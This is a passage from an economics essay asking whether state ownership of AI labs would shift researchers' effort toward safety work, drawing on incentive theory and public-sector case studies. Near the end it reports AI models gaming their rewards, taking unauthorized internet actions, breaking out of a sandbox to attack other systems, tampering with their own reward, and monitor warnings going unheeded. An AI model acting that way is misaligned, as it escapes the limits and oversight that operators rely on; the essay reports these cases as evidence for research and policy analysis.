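Suppose a researcher at a government lab has 10 units of effort to divide between capability and safety work, and the more effort she puts into either, the more her results on it reveal about her ability. Her superiors weight each set of results by the effort they expect her to put into that task, so if they expect 6 units on capability and 4 on safety, the weights are 6 and 4. She scores 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52 if she does as they expect and 6 × 10 = 60 if she works only on capability, so she drops the safety work. Once her superiors learn to ignore her safety results, working only on capability is the best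 choice for her career.

Conversely, if everyone expects safety work, capability results count for nothing and she puts all 10 units into safety. An even split is possible only if her superiors expect exactly that, and a slight preference for either task would upset it. Tirole assumed that both results were equally noisy. Since safety results are often noisier, superiors would give them less weight, and an even split would probably shift towards capability.

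An agency's mission can determine which tasks its staff put first. Tirole thought that a founding law, a forceful leader or professional norms could settle what staff expect others to notice. This is encouraging for a lab with a clear safety mission, but work outside the mission then suffers. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who in 1989 listed tasks that agencies neglect because they fall outside the mission, such as embassy security for diplomats and counterintelligence for intelligence officers. Several of Wilson's examples are protective tasks like these, which is a bad sign for safety work in a lab whose mission is to build the best AI.

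Having several masters can also weaken rewards. Dixit (2002), in *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector*, reviewed incentive theory alongside case studies of public agencies. In the simplest version of his theory of many masters, each one rewards the work it wants and discourages work for the others, so the rewards partly cancel. The effect is the same as multiplying the agent's risk aversion by the number of masters. The researcher in the earlier single-task example, who keeps half of the value she produces under one master, would keep a fifth under four (say Congress, the White House, the military and a regulator).

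This gives some support to premise 4, because having many masters makes strong rewards harder to arrange, though still possible. The argument requires the masters to want different things. If all four wanted to beat China to the next model, their rewards would add up. *Incentives in Common Agency* also describes a monitoring scheme under which several masters could coordinate, so that the agent would see her tasks as complementary ways of earning income.

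### Federal pay and dismissal

US civil-service pay is much flatter than pay in technology companies. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with 10 steps each. An employee whose work is acceptable moves up a step every one to three years and takes 18 years to reach the top step of a grade, which pays about 30 percent more than the bottom step. The law also caps salaries on the scale at a little under $200,000 in 2026.

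Performance still affects pay. An outstanding rating can bring an extra step, worth around 3 percent of salary, and an agency may pay a cash award of up to 10 percent of salary, or 20 percent for exceptional work. For a researcher on $190,000, the largest possible award would be $38,000. That is much more than the $770 her shares gained in the earlier example, though agencies rarely pay awards near the limit.

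Dismissing a government employee is slow. Once she has completed a probationary period, her agency usually has to document poor performance or misconduct, give 30 days' notice and let her respond, and she can normally appeal to an independent board. These protections make it safer for her to spend a month on a check that finds nothing, but they also make it harder to remove someone who does very little.

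Government jobs have become less secure for some staff. In January 2025, President Trump revived a job category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, whose members lose the usual right to appeal a dismissal. The administration estimated that it would cover about 50,000 jobs that influence policy. Senior staff at a government AI lab could well be among them, and they would then have a stronger reason to please their political superiors.

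A government lab might not use the General Schedule. Congress has allowed several financial regulators to set their own pay, and a lab competing with Google for researchers would have a good case for the same freedom. The more the government matched private pay to recruit researchers, the more it might also copy private-sector bonuses.

A researcher on the General Schedule could still leave for the private sector. In *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis studied how agencies can encourage employees to acquire expertise and stay. They found that the right policies are quite different when the private sector pays a premium for that expertise. AI must be an extreme case. If a visible success can double a civil servant's chance of a multimillion-dollar offer, her flat $190,000 salary may hardly affect what she chooses to work on.

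### Death ceilings in China

In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province annual ceilings on accidental deaths, with separate ceilings for different types of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. Officials earned no bonus or shares for staying below it, so the program shows how promotion incentives work without financial rewards.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared the deaths each province reported with its ceiling. If officials had reported honestly, about as many provinces should have ended the year just above the ceiling as just below it, since nobody can control accidental deaths that precisely. Instead, the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling in every category of accident. This drop suggests that officials manipulated the figures, perhaps by leaving deaths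 out or classifying them as something else.

Some of the improvement may have been real. Provinces that also gave safety incentives to city officials reported larger falls in deaths. But the same officials supplied the figures, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was real. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the safety inspector, who might both improve safety and manipulate the measure.

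Population policy provides a second Chinese example. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, found that mayors who reported better enforcement of the One Child Policy were more likely to win promotion. When the researchers used a measure that the mayors couldn't manipulate, good performance no longer predicted promotion, so the system was apparently rewarding the reports.

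Both cases are strong evidence against the idea that government jobs inherently carry weak rewards. Promotion may matter more to a Chinese official, who has few comparable employers to choose from, than to an American AI researcher. But the death ceilings also point to a risk in trying to improve a government lab by rewarding safety directly. If the politicians overseeing the lab judged its safety by the number of reported incidents, for example, staff would have a reason to report fewer.

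### NASA before the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The damage let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organizational culture as much as the foam.

NASA's managers were on government pay scales, and no benchmark bonus or share price depended on the flight. But NASA had promised to launch, by 19 February 2004, a module that would complete the core of its part of the International Space Station. The station was over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put the agency on probation. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline.

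While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers requested pictures of the wing three times but got none. The Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. Managers also worried that an investigation into the foam would delay later flights.

NASA could easily tell whether a shuttle launched on time, but the danger from foam was hard to measure, since pieces had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. So NASA had the conditions for a multitask problem even though its managers' pay was fairly flat.

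The accident shows how political attention can make meeting a deadline a strong reward for people who would have earned the same salary if the launch had slipped. But it isn't evidence that a private company would have been more careful. Schedule pressure was also one of several causes, along with years of budget cuts and a habit of treating foam strikes as routine. And most of the people who worked on the shuttle were employed by contractors, which could earn performance fees.

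### Los Alamos after 2006

The Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, belongs to the federal government, but its scientists aren't civil servants. The University of California ran it for more than 60 years. In June 2006, after a series of safety and security problems, the government handed the contract to a company jointly owned by the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other businesses.

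The new contract raised the maximum annual fee from about $8 million to more than $70 million, and much of the fee depended on how the government rated the company's performance. Good ratings could also extend the contract. The rewards for measured performance became much stronger even though the state still owned the laboratory.

In February 2014, a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground storage site and released radioactive material. Staff had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The laboratory was hurrying to remove 3,706 cubic meters of waste by a June deadline. A manager can count cubic meters more easily than check the chemistry inside each drum, so the accident looks like a multitask problem. But faulty written instructions also contributed, and the laboratory might have made the same mistake under the old contract.

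The government then cut the company's fee for the year by about 90 percent, to roughly $6 million. The fee therefore rewarded safety too, but only after an accident that everyone could see. Such a fee gives the contractor little extra reason to look for dangers that may not appear until after its contract ends.

The fee went to the company, and the scientists still received salaries. How strongly the fee motivated them depended on what their managers chose to reward, as with the teachers in Acemoglu and colleagues' school. If Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing is right, a government AI project could likewise be state-owned and keep nearly all of a private lab's incentives.

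### Which rewards would remain

The effect of state ownership on the researcher with the benchmark depends on which reward is driving her and who employs her.

| Reward | If she is a civil servant | If she works for a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Disappear | May remain, if the contractor has shares to offer |
| Personal bonuses | Small, with a legal limit | The contractor decides, and may link them to its fee |
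| Promotion | Remains, and may matter more without the others | Remains |
| Offers from other labs | Remain while private or foreign labs are hiring | Remain |
| Deadlines | May become stronger if politicians set them | May become stronger if the fee depends on them |
| Comparison with rivals | Weaker at home if the state owns every lab, but foreign rivals remain | The same |

Shares and large bonuses are the rewards that government employment is most likely to weaken. They are also the rewards with the least evidence of a link to individual benchmark results in private labs. Removing them would lower researchers' pay but do little to change which task pays better.

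If a civil-service lab promoted people by seniority, the link between the researcher's benchmark score and her career would weaken, and slow dismissal would weaken it too. If the lab promoted people for visible successes, the link could be as strong as it is now. Going by Tirole's model, the strength of the link would depend on which work her superiors expect and notice, and the lab's founding mission would influence that more than its pay scale would.

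A foreign rival may matter most to that mission. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a government to relax partly because nobody can compare it with a competitor. But a lab that the US government founded to stay ahead of China would be compared with its rival whenever a new Chinese model came out, and the president would probably hear about it quickly.

Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe for pay in a lab staffed by civil servants. It is weak for a lab run by a contractor, and it could be false for rewards as a whole. It would be strongest for a lab that had no deadline to beat a rival and didn't base promotions on benchmark scores, but the commission that asked Congress for a new Manhattan Project wanted a race to AGI.

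## Whether effort moves or falls when rewards weaken

Premise 5 is that effort no longer spent on capability work would go to safety work. Nobody seems to have tested this in an AI lab. But economists have compared strong and weak rewards for bus drivers, teachers, hospital managers, civil servants and scientists, and the responses differed quite a bit from job to job.

Field studies rarely record the hours needed to calculate a diversion share. They record exam scores, waiting times or accidents, and most cover what happened after a reward was introduced or strengthened. We have to guess from those results what would happen if the reward weakened.

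Suppose an employer introduces a bonus, and the rewarded work improves without other work suffering. There is then little reason to expect the other work to improve when the bonus is removed, so the diversion share would be about zero. That result would support using bonuses and weaken the case for the government lab.

### Bus drivers on commission and on fixed wages

Until 2007, most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned money for each passenger, while drivers at two companies earned a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two pay systems on similar routes. An earlier version (2005) puts the commission at 10 to 20 percent of a fare worth about 50 US cents.

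Passengers care about the spacing of buses as well as the number of them. If the gaps between buses average μ minutes and have variance σ², someone who arrives at a random moment waits this long on average:

μ/2 + σ²/(2μ)

If a bus comes exactly every 10 minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, the average gap is still 10 but the variance is 64, so the average wait is 8.2 minutes. A driver on commission dislikes uneven gaps too, because a bus that closely follows another finds few people at the stops. These drivers paid freelancers, known as *sapos* (frogs), to stand at bus stops and tell them when the last bus had passed.

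Passengers waited 13 percent less on the commission routes, but the commission drivers had 67 percent more accidents per kilometer. Turned around, this means that fixed wages went with waits about 15 percent longer and 40 percent fewer accidents. (The 2005 version had a smaller difference in waits, about 10 percent, and the same difference in accidents.)

Of the field evidence, this result best supports the case for a government lab, since flatter pay went with worse service but much better safety. The two groups of drivers worked for different companies, which may have had different buses, training and hiring. But 63 percent of the commission drivers who answered a survey said they always tried to pass the bus in front when the two were traveling together, so it is plausible that the commission caused some of the accidents.

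It is harder to say that effort moved. A driver who stops racing the bus ahead can become safer without putting the saved effort into safety, because the racing caused the danger. Accidents could therefore fall by 40 percent even if none of the saved effort went to safety, which would be a diversion share of zero.

In an AI lab, a weaker reward for speed would make a researcher less tempted to skip a test before a release or switch off a safeguard that slows down training. The check for hidden aims is different because it requires her to do extra work, and slowing down gives her time for that work without ensuring that she does it.

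We also learn little about baseline effort from the fixed-wage drivers. A company can see whether a bus reached the end of its route, so its drivers have to do most of the job however they are paid. It is harder for a lab to see whether a researcher looking at model transcripts is thinking about something else.

### Kenyan teachers and the exams that earned prizes

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied primary school teachers in Kenya, who had very flat pay. Their raises and promotions depended mostly on education and experience. They had a powerful union, and the government found it difficult to fire them. They earned about five times the country's GDP per person. On unannounced visits, about 20 percent of teachers were absent from school, and observers found 27 percent absent from class.

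In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from a group of 100. Teachers of grades 4 to 8 could win a suit, a tea set, plates or bed linen, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, if their school did well or improved enough on the district exams. The charity counted pupils who missed the exam as having very low scores, so that teachers wouldn't encourage weak pupils to stay at home. The scheme ran for two years, and 24 of the 50 schools won something each year.

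By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that decided the prizes. About two thirds of this difference came from persuading more pupils to take the exam. The rest came from higher marks, which were about 0.14 standard deviations above those in the other schools, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On a separate exam that carried no prizes and had few multiple-choice questions, the difference was close to zero.

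Teachers in the prize schools held more preparation sessions outside normal hours. They were no more likely to turn up for work or set homework, and just as many of their pupils dropped out. Because the rewarded results improved while the unrewarded ones stayed about the same, total effort probably rose a little.

Multitask theory allows effort to fall without moving to other tasks, but only if the tasks barely compete. Glewwe and colleagues note that exam drilling could have harmed broader learning if it were a substitute for broader teaching, but they saw no sign of harm. Teachers seem to have done the drilling during evenings, weekends and holidays. If so, removing the prize would give them back that time and leave their regular lessons unchanged.

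Because the scheme ended, it is more useful than most for studying what happens when rewards weaken. In 2000, with no prizes on offer, the former prize schools lost their advantage on the prize formula, and their pupils were no less likely to drop out than others. Nobody recorded how the teachers spent their time that year.

The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a high diversion share. The 95 percent confidence interval for the unrewarded exam runs from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11. At the bottom of that range, pupils lost as much on the unrewarded exam as they gained on the rewarded one. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two exams isn't statistically significant either. The study is therefore weaker evidence of narrow teaching than it first appears.

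The absences support the opposite worry, that people on flat pay do less. The teachers had secure jobs and good salaries, and they missed one day in five. But the prizes barely changed attendance, with an estimated effect of a fifth of a percentage point. Headmasters gained nothing from enforcing the rules, and doing so meant dealing with the teacher and the union. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an agent on flat pay works as much as her manager asks, up to her baseline, but hardly anyone in these schools made such demands of teachers.

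An AI researcher probably has a higher baseline level of effort than that. She competed hard for her job and may love the work. Her colleagues would notice if she skipped work every Friday, but they might not notice if she checked the model half-heartedly.

Teachers responded differently in a randomized trial in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, which Glewwe and colleagues describe. Paying teachers for exam results also improved scores in subjects that earned no bonus. If the children learned more, teaching the two sets of subjects was complementary, and removing the bonus would have reduced learning in both. The children may instead have become better at taking tests.

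### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals are a harder test for the theory, because the reward was strong and patients' lives depended on the neglected work. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency inpatient treatment, starting at 18 months and falling to six by the end of 2005. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", managers who missed the target could lose their jobs, and successful ones got more freedom to run their hospitals.

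Scotland ran its hospitals under the same national policy until 1999 but didn't adopt the regime. Its government kept a 12-month guarantee but didn't publish each hospital's results or threaten its managers. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how hospitals in the two countries changed between 1997 and 2004, using all emergency admission records and a sample of non-emergency ones.

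| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Non-emergency admissions | Up 11% |
| Length of stay | No clear change |
| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | Down 0.33 percentage points, from an average of 1.7% |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | Down 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 15.8% |
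| Deaths within 30 days, all emergencies | No clear change |

So the rewarded work improved, the other work held up or improved, and total output rose. In the published version, Propper and colleagues (2010) conclude that hospitals met the targets without diverting activity from less well monitored care.

Scotland, which had weaker rewards than England, stands in for the government lab. Its hospitals treated fewer non-emergency patients over time, and long waits became more common. If Scottish doctors had put the effort they saved into better care, Scottish death rates should have fallen faster than English ones. They fell more slowly, which suggests a diversion share near zero.

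The managers did manipulate the lists somewhat. They could suspend patients who weren't ready for treatment or remove them from the list, and neither group counted towards the target. Among English hospitals, those at the 90th percentile of pressure from the targets admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than those at the 10th, removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more. Propper and colleagues found no harm to patients' health from this, but they call their measures of quality crude. The measures mostly cover people who received hospital treatment, and a patient removed from the list may not have received any.

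Their measures of neglected work have a similar weakness. The number of emergency admissions depends mainly on how many people have emergencies, so it would be a poor measure of whether doctors neglected those patients. Death rates are better, but a hospital can leave patients frightened, unwashed or in pain without its death rate rising much.

Stafford Hospital was an extreme case. Patients there suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009, and in 2013 a public inquiry led by Robert Francis concluded that the hospital's leaders had put national targets, finances and the hospital's status ahead of acceptable care. The government investigated Stafford because it had failed, so this one case can't overturn a national average, but it does show that an average can hide disastrous care at a single hospital.

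The theory is about work nobody can measure, but this study, like every test of the theory, has to measure that work somehow to find out whether people neglected it. The evidence will therefore come mostly from work that outsiders can measure, even if the employer doesn't reward it. Deaths are recorded, for example, but if a lab neglects its search for hidden aims in its models, there may be nothing to count until those aims become apparent.

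Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons why the targets worked so well. Nearly everyone agreed that waits were too long, so the target may have given staff a shared mission and encouraged extra effort at little cost. The government announced the targets years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganize. The health service was also receiving more money, although the results held when the researchers adjusted for it.

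Money also matters because an organization can use it to add effort to one task without taking effort from another. A hospital under pressure to shorten waits can hire another surgeon, while one surgeon has only so many hours. Similarly, an AI lab can try to improve a benchmark score by hiring more people to work on it and leave the safety team alone. Diversion of effort may therefore be a bigger problem for a researcher who does both kinds of work than for the lab that employs her.

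Emergency departments had a separate target, to deal with patients within four hours. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the summary of a study which estimated that the policy cut waits by 19 minutes and deaths among affected patients by 14 percent. Doctors also admitted more people for expensive care than they otherwise would have. The economists thought the shorter waits saved the lives. A target can do a lot of good if what it measures is itself dangerous, as a long wait in an emergency department is. Improving a model's benchmark score doesn't usually make the model safer in the same direct way.

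### Civil servants with more freedom

Evidence from Nigeria's civil service offers some hope that officials will work well without strong rewards, while evidence from Kenyan schools and English hospitals offers little. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, collected engineers' independent assessments of how complete 4,700 public projects were. They also surveyed management in the agencies responsible, using questions based on a well-known survey of private firms.

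Agencies that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In an earlier version of the study, Rasul and Rogger (2013) estimated that completion rates were 18 percent higher in agencies one standard deviation higher on autonomy, and 14 percent lower in agencies one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. Overall, 38 percent of projects never started.

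Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in Ghana, using progress reports on 3,600 projects. Rasul and colleagues (2017) present the Ghanaian work as a check on whether their Nigerian results would hold in a similar country with different measures. The results held, which makes it less likely that the pattern was a fluke.

These studies measure completed projects and have no separate task that officials could neglect, so they provide evidence on total effort. If officials needed strong rewards to work at all, agencies with weaker rewards should have finished fewer projects, but they did not. Monitoring may take time away from projects because officials have to write reports and wait for approval, or officials with more freedom may care more about the result.

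Neither study assigned management practices at random, so causation could also run the other way. A minister may well impose more monitoring on an agency that often fails to finish its work, and may give good agencies more autonomy. The survey also combined incentives and monitoring into one score, so we can't tell how much of the association is related to rewards.

Even if the pattern is causal, flat pay wouldn't be enough for a government lab, because researchers also need some freedom to move their own hours into safety work. The successful agencies left decisions to their officials, while Aschenbrenner expects a government AI project to watch its staff constantly, and a president might want a say in what they work on. Such a lab could have civil-service pay and still resemble the agencies that finished less.

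### Scientists with time to fail

Academic science is closer to an AI lab than buses or hospitals are. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, mostly gives scientists grants for particular projects. These grants last a few years and are hard to renew without results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is fairly tolerant of early failure.

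Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists. The HHMI scientists went on to publish 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent in their field. They also moved further into new topics.

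They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. This makes the result more convincing, because people who take more risks should both fail and succeed more often.

For HHMI scientists, a weaker short-term reward seems to have moved effort from safe projects to risky ones without reducing total effort. The diversion share could be high, perhaps above 1. But these scientists also received generous funding, and it is difficult to separate its effect from that of the weaker short-term reward.

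HHMI didn't offer flat rewards either. After five years its reviewers looked at what a scientist had discovered, and someone who had discovered nothing could lose the appointment. Its scientists also still wanted prizes and a reputation. HHMI kept judging people but changed when it did so and how it treated early failure.

This helps a researcher whose safety project might take three years to work. It helps less with the check for hidden aims, because five years of work on the check can produce the same clean report as one week. A safety researcher who has wasted five years may therefore still have a good record of models that passed, whereas a biologist would usually have no discovery to show for that time.

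HHMI also chose people who had already shown they would work hard without much supervision. Safety researchers who took lower pay to work on AI risk may resemble them, so their baseline effort could be high. A government that bought a lab shouldn't assume the same of all its staff.

Drug companies have a version of the two-task problem. They want their scientists to do basic research, which keeps the company in touch with the wider field, and applied research, which leads to drugs. In *Balancing Incentives* (1999), Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern used internal data on individual research programs. They found that companies that strongly rewarded basic research through promotions also strongly rewarded applied research, by moving more of the budget to successful programs.

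Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this pairing if the two kinds of research compete for a scientist's effort. A company that strengthens the reward for drug discovery alone will lose basic research, so it should strengthen both. The finding suggests that managers in a real research business were worried enough about diversion to act. It could also mean only that some companies favor strong incentives for everything.

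Cockburn and colleagues studied rewards, so their results don't show how the scientists divided their time or whether they would have worked less with weaker rewards. The companies they studied also had a usable measure of basic research, because outside scientists could read it and judge the researchers' standing. AI labs can evaluate published safety research in much the same way, but they would have more trouble evaluating a check that they keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

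### What a cut in rewards might do

The table reports the results in reverse, as if an employer had removed the stronger reward. Most entries therefore rest on the assumption that weakening a reward undoes what strengthening it did. The exceptions are Kenya, where the prizes did end, and the HHMI study, in which scientists did move to a more patient funder.

| People | Reward removed | Rewarded work | Other work | Total effort |
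|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago bus drivers | Commission on fares | Waits about 15% longer | About 40% fewer accidents | Unknown |
| Kenyan teachers | Prizes for exam results | Exam gains disappear | No clear improvement | Slightly lower |
| English hospital managers | Jobs at risk over waits | Average wait 13 days longer | No clear improvement | Probably lower |
| Nigerian civil servants | Incentives and monitoring | More projects completed | Unknown | Possibly higher |
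| US life scientists | Short grants that punish failure | 39% more papers | More research on new topics | Probably higher |

The bus drivers became safer because they stopped doing something dangerous. Scientists explored more after a funder gave them money, freedom and a later deadline. Premise 5 requires that at least some staff who lose a bonus will then choose to spend the spare hours on dull protective work that nobody can check, and neither case shows people doing that.

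The diversion share therefore seems likely to be closer to 0 than to 1 for a researcher who mainly enjoys capability work. Her time might go to capability projects she likes more, or to her family. The share could be much higher for a colleague who already worries about hidden aims and keeps putting off the check because of a benchmark deadline. A government lab's overall share would depend on how many of each kind of researcher it employed, which flat pay would also change.

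The worked examples in earlier sections ignored the fact that people can leave. Glewwe and colleagues thought this mattered little in Kenya, where people queued for teaching jobs, but AI researchers have many more options. If the colleague who loves leaderboards quits a government lab for Google, the lab's staff will look more devoted to safety on average, even though nobody spends more time on it and he continues his capability work at Google.

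### The data that would help

None of these studies measures safety research in an AI lab. A lab could produce much better evidence by changing the rewards for only some of its staff. For example, it could tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that benchmark results won't affect their pay or promotion for the next year. The teams would have to believe the promise, or they would keep prioritizing benchmark results in case their managers changed their minds.

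The lab would then need a record of the hours spent on each kind of work before and after the change. Asking people how they spent their time isn't reliable enough. In the Kenyan study, 75 percent of teachers in the prize schools said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Calendars, code records and logs of computer use would be harder to embellish, though they would miss the time people spend thinking.

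Measuring only hours would also miss a researcher who does the check half-heartedly. To catch this, experts could review a sample of safety work without knowing whose rewards had changed. They couldn't always tell whether a clean result was right, but they could see how many explanations the researcher had considered and whether she had followed up on anything odd.

A small trial could easily mislead. Suppose the change leads people to spend four fewer hours a week on capability work. They would add one hour of safety work if the diversion share were 0.25, and four if it were 1. If individual changes in weekly safety hours have a standard deviation of 10, the lab would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling these cases apart. It would need more if teammates' hours tend to change together. The largest labs have enough staff for this, but probably not enough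 safety researchers, so the trial would have to include people who mostly work on capability.

Labs may already have some of the data. Under OpenAI's two-year holding rule, some staff could sell millions of dollars of stock in October 2025 while colleagues with slightly newer shares had to wait. The company could compare how the two groups spent their time afterwards. Those who sold would need the next bonus less, which is a little like having a weaker reward. But wealth also makes people want more free time, so the comparison would probably exaggerate how much work a lab loses when it flattens pay.

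Researchers running such a study should also track who leaves and where they go. Otherwise, if a lab lost its most ambitious capability researchers to a rival, they could mistake any resulting rise in average safety hours for a diversion share.

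## Separate jobs, rules and better measures as alternatives

A private lab could protect safety work without cutting anyone's bonus by giving it to people who do nothing else, restricting the work that competes with it, or measuring safety better and rewarding it. If any of these works, it would count against premise 6, that private labs have no easier remedy than a change of owner. The diversion share, which nobody knows for an AI lab, would also matter much less.

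### Separate jobs

In the last part of their 1991 article, Holmström and Milgrom model an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. As in Proposition 1, each worker finds effort equally burdensome on every task. The employer can measure every task, but some measures are much noisier than others.

Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 5 is that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Suppose two researchers each do half the benchmark work and half the safety work, and the lab rewards both of them for both results. Each researcher's pay then depends on the luck in both scores. If one does all the benchmark work and the other does all the safety work, they can work the same hours for the same rate of reward, but each score affects only one person's pay. The lab gets the same work, and the researchers bear half as much risk in total.

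Under Propositions 6 and 7, one worker should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load, and the other should get those that are easiest to measure. The employer can then reward the second worker strongly, because that worker has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect.

An earlier example shows how much this could help. On flat pay, the researcher willingly did 4 units of work. A reward of 3 per unit of capability work raised her total to 7 units, none of it on safety. The table shows the results for two such researchers at a lab that needs both kinds of work (its benefit is 6√(t₁t₂), as before).

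| Arrangement | Capability work | Safety work | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have mixed jobs and the reward | 14 | 0 | −9 |
| Both have mixed jobs and flat pay | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| One does capability work for the reward, the other does safety work on flat pay | 7 | 4 | 27.2 |

A government lab with flat pay for everyone would be in the second row. Separate jobs produce as much safety work as flat pay for everyone, and more capability work.

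In this theory, the employer sorts tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, whatever their purpose. Improving jailbreak scores could therefore go to someone who earns a bonus, while checking models for hidden aims should go to someone who doesn't. Separating the jobs this way would also remove the multitask problem within safety teams.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has separated the jobs completely. Its civil servants, who work within the British government's science and technology department, test AI models and study how to make them safer, but they don't build frontier models. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, much of it an allowance for technical skills on top of an ordinary civil service salary. Average pay and share awards at OpenAI's British subsidiary were about 16 times the top of that range.

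The institute has produced a good deal of work while paying these salaries. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing models, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 of them. Its researchers also wrote the Bowkis et al. paper on why safety cases are hard to judge. Anthropic credits the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, with work that "materially improved the security of our systems", although Anthropic has reasons to be polite about government agencies that test its products.

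The institute also reported in August 2026 that, during one of its own cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access.

People on civil service pay can do useful safety research, but this doesn't show whether staff at a mixed lab would shift their effort if their rewards weakened. The institute's researchers have no benchmark work to give up, so they have no diversion share to measure. They also chose safety work over much better pay, unlike most of the staff a government would inherit if it took over a lab.

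State employment may not be essential either, and limiting the job to safety work seems to matter more than who the employer is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also employs people to do only safety work.

### Safety work inside capability work

A lab can't give all its safety work to separate staff, because some of it consists of building the AI model carefully. Holmström and Milgrom admit that their theory assumes employers can divide up tasks more freely than they really can. A factory worker on piece rates can always work faster and take less care, and her employer can't hire someone else to take care for her.

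Anthropic's training environments are a good example. These are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a model learns by trying to score well on many of them. Building one is capability work. But if the model can get a high score by cheating, it learns to cheat, so building the environment well is also safety work.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than the company could check them. In April, the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

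To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox (the closed area it was supposed to work in) and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The company's public models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. The staff who build environments can evidently improve or harm safety a great deal.

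Separate reviewers help, but they can only partly replace careful builders. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also says that many of its safety goals need people in many departments to work together. A bonus for building training environments quickly would still be a problem in a company with an excellent safety team.

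### Rules against competing work

An employer can also get more work on one task by forbidding the tasks that compete with it. In Holmström and Milgrom's Propositions 3 and 4, a worker divides her time between her job and her own projects. Her employer can ban a project but can't control how long she spends on the ones it allows. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a limit of 2 percent of the working day would be harder to enforce.

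Suppose an hour of safety work is worth 3 to a lab, but the lab measures the work so badly that it can reward a researcher only 1 an hour for it. The researcher also has a side project, a flashy demonstration that would help her get her next job. Spending t hours on the project is worth 4t − ½t² to her. She works on it until another hour is worth only as much to her as the reward for an hour of safety work. This happens when 4 − t = 1, so she spends 3 hours on the project.

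The project is then worth 7.5 to her, but 3 hours of safety work would be worth 9 to the lab, so the lab should ban the project. If better measurement let the lab pay 2.5 an hour, she would spend only 1.5 hours on the project. The project would then be worth about 4.9 to her, compared with 4.5 for the same time on safety work, so the lab should allow it. Strict rules therefore make the most sense when work is hard to measure, and Holmström and Milgrom suggest this is why bureaucracies have so many of them.

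A ban also moves effort more reliably than a weaker reward does. In this model, the researcher's total hours depend only on the reward for her main job, so a ban moves all 3 hours to safety work and the diversion share is 1. This result requires that she was already doing some safety work. If the researcher who did 7 units of capability work for a bonus could do only safety work, she would drop back to the 4 units she is happy to do without a bonus.

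Reserving a resource for safety can have a similar effect. If some of a lab's chips are available only for safety experiments, safety researchers don't have to compete for them with the team training the next model.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

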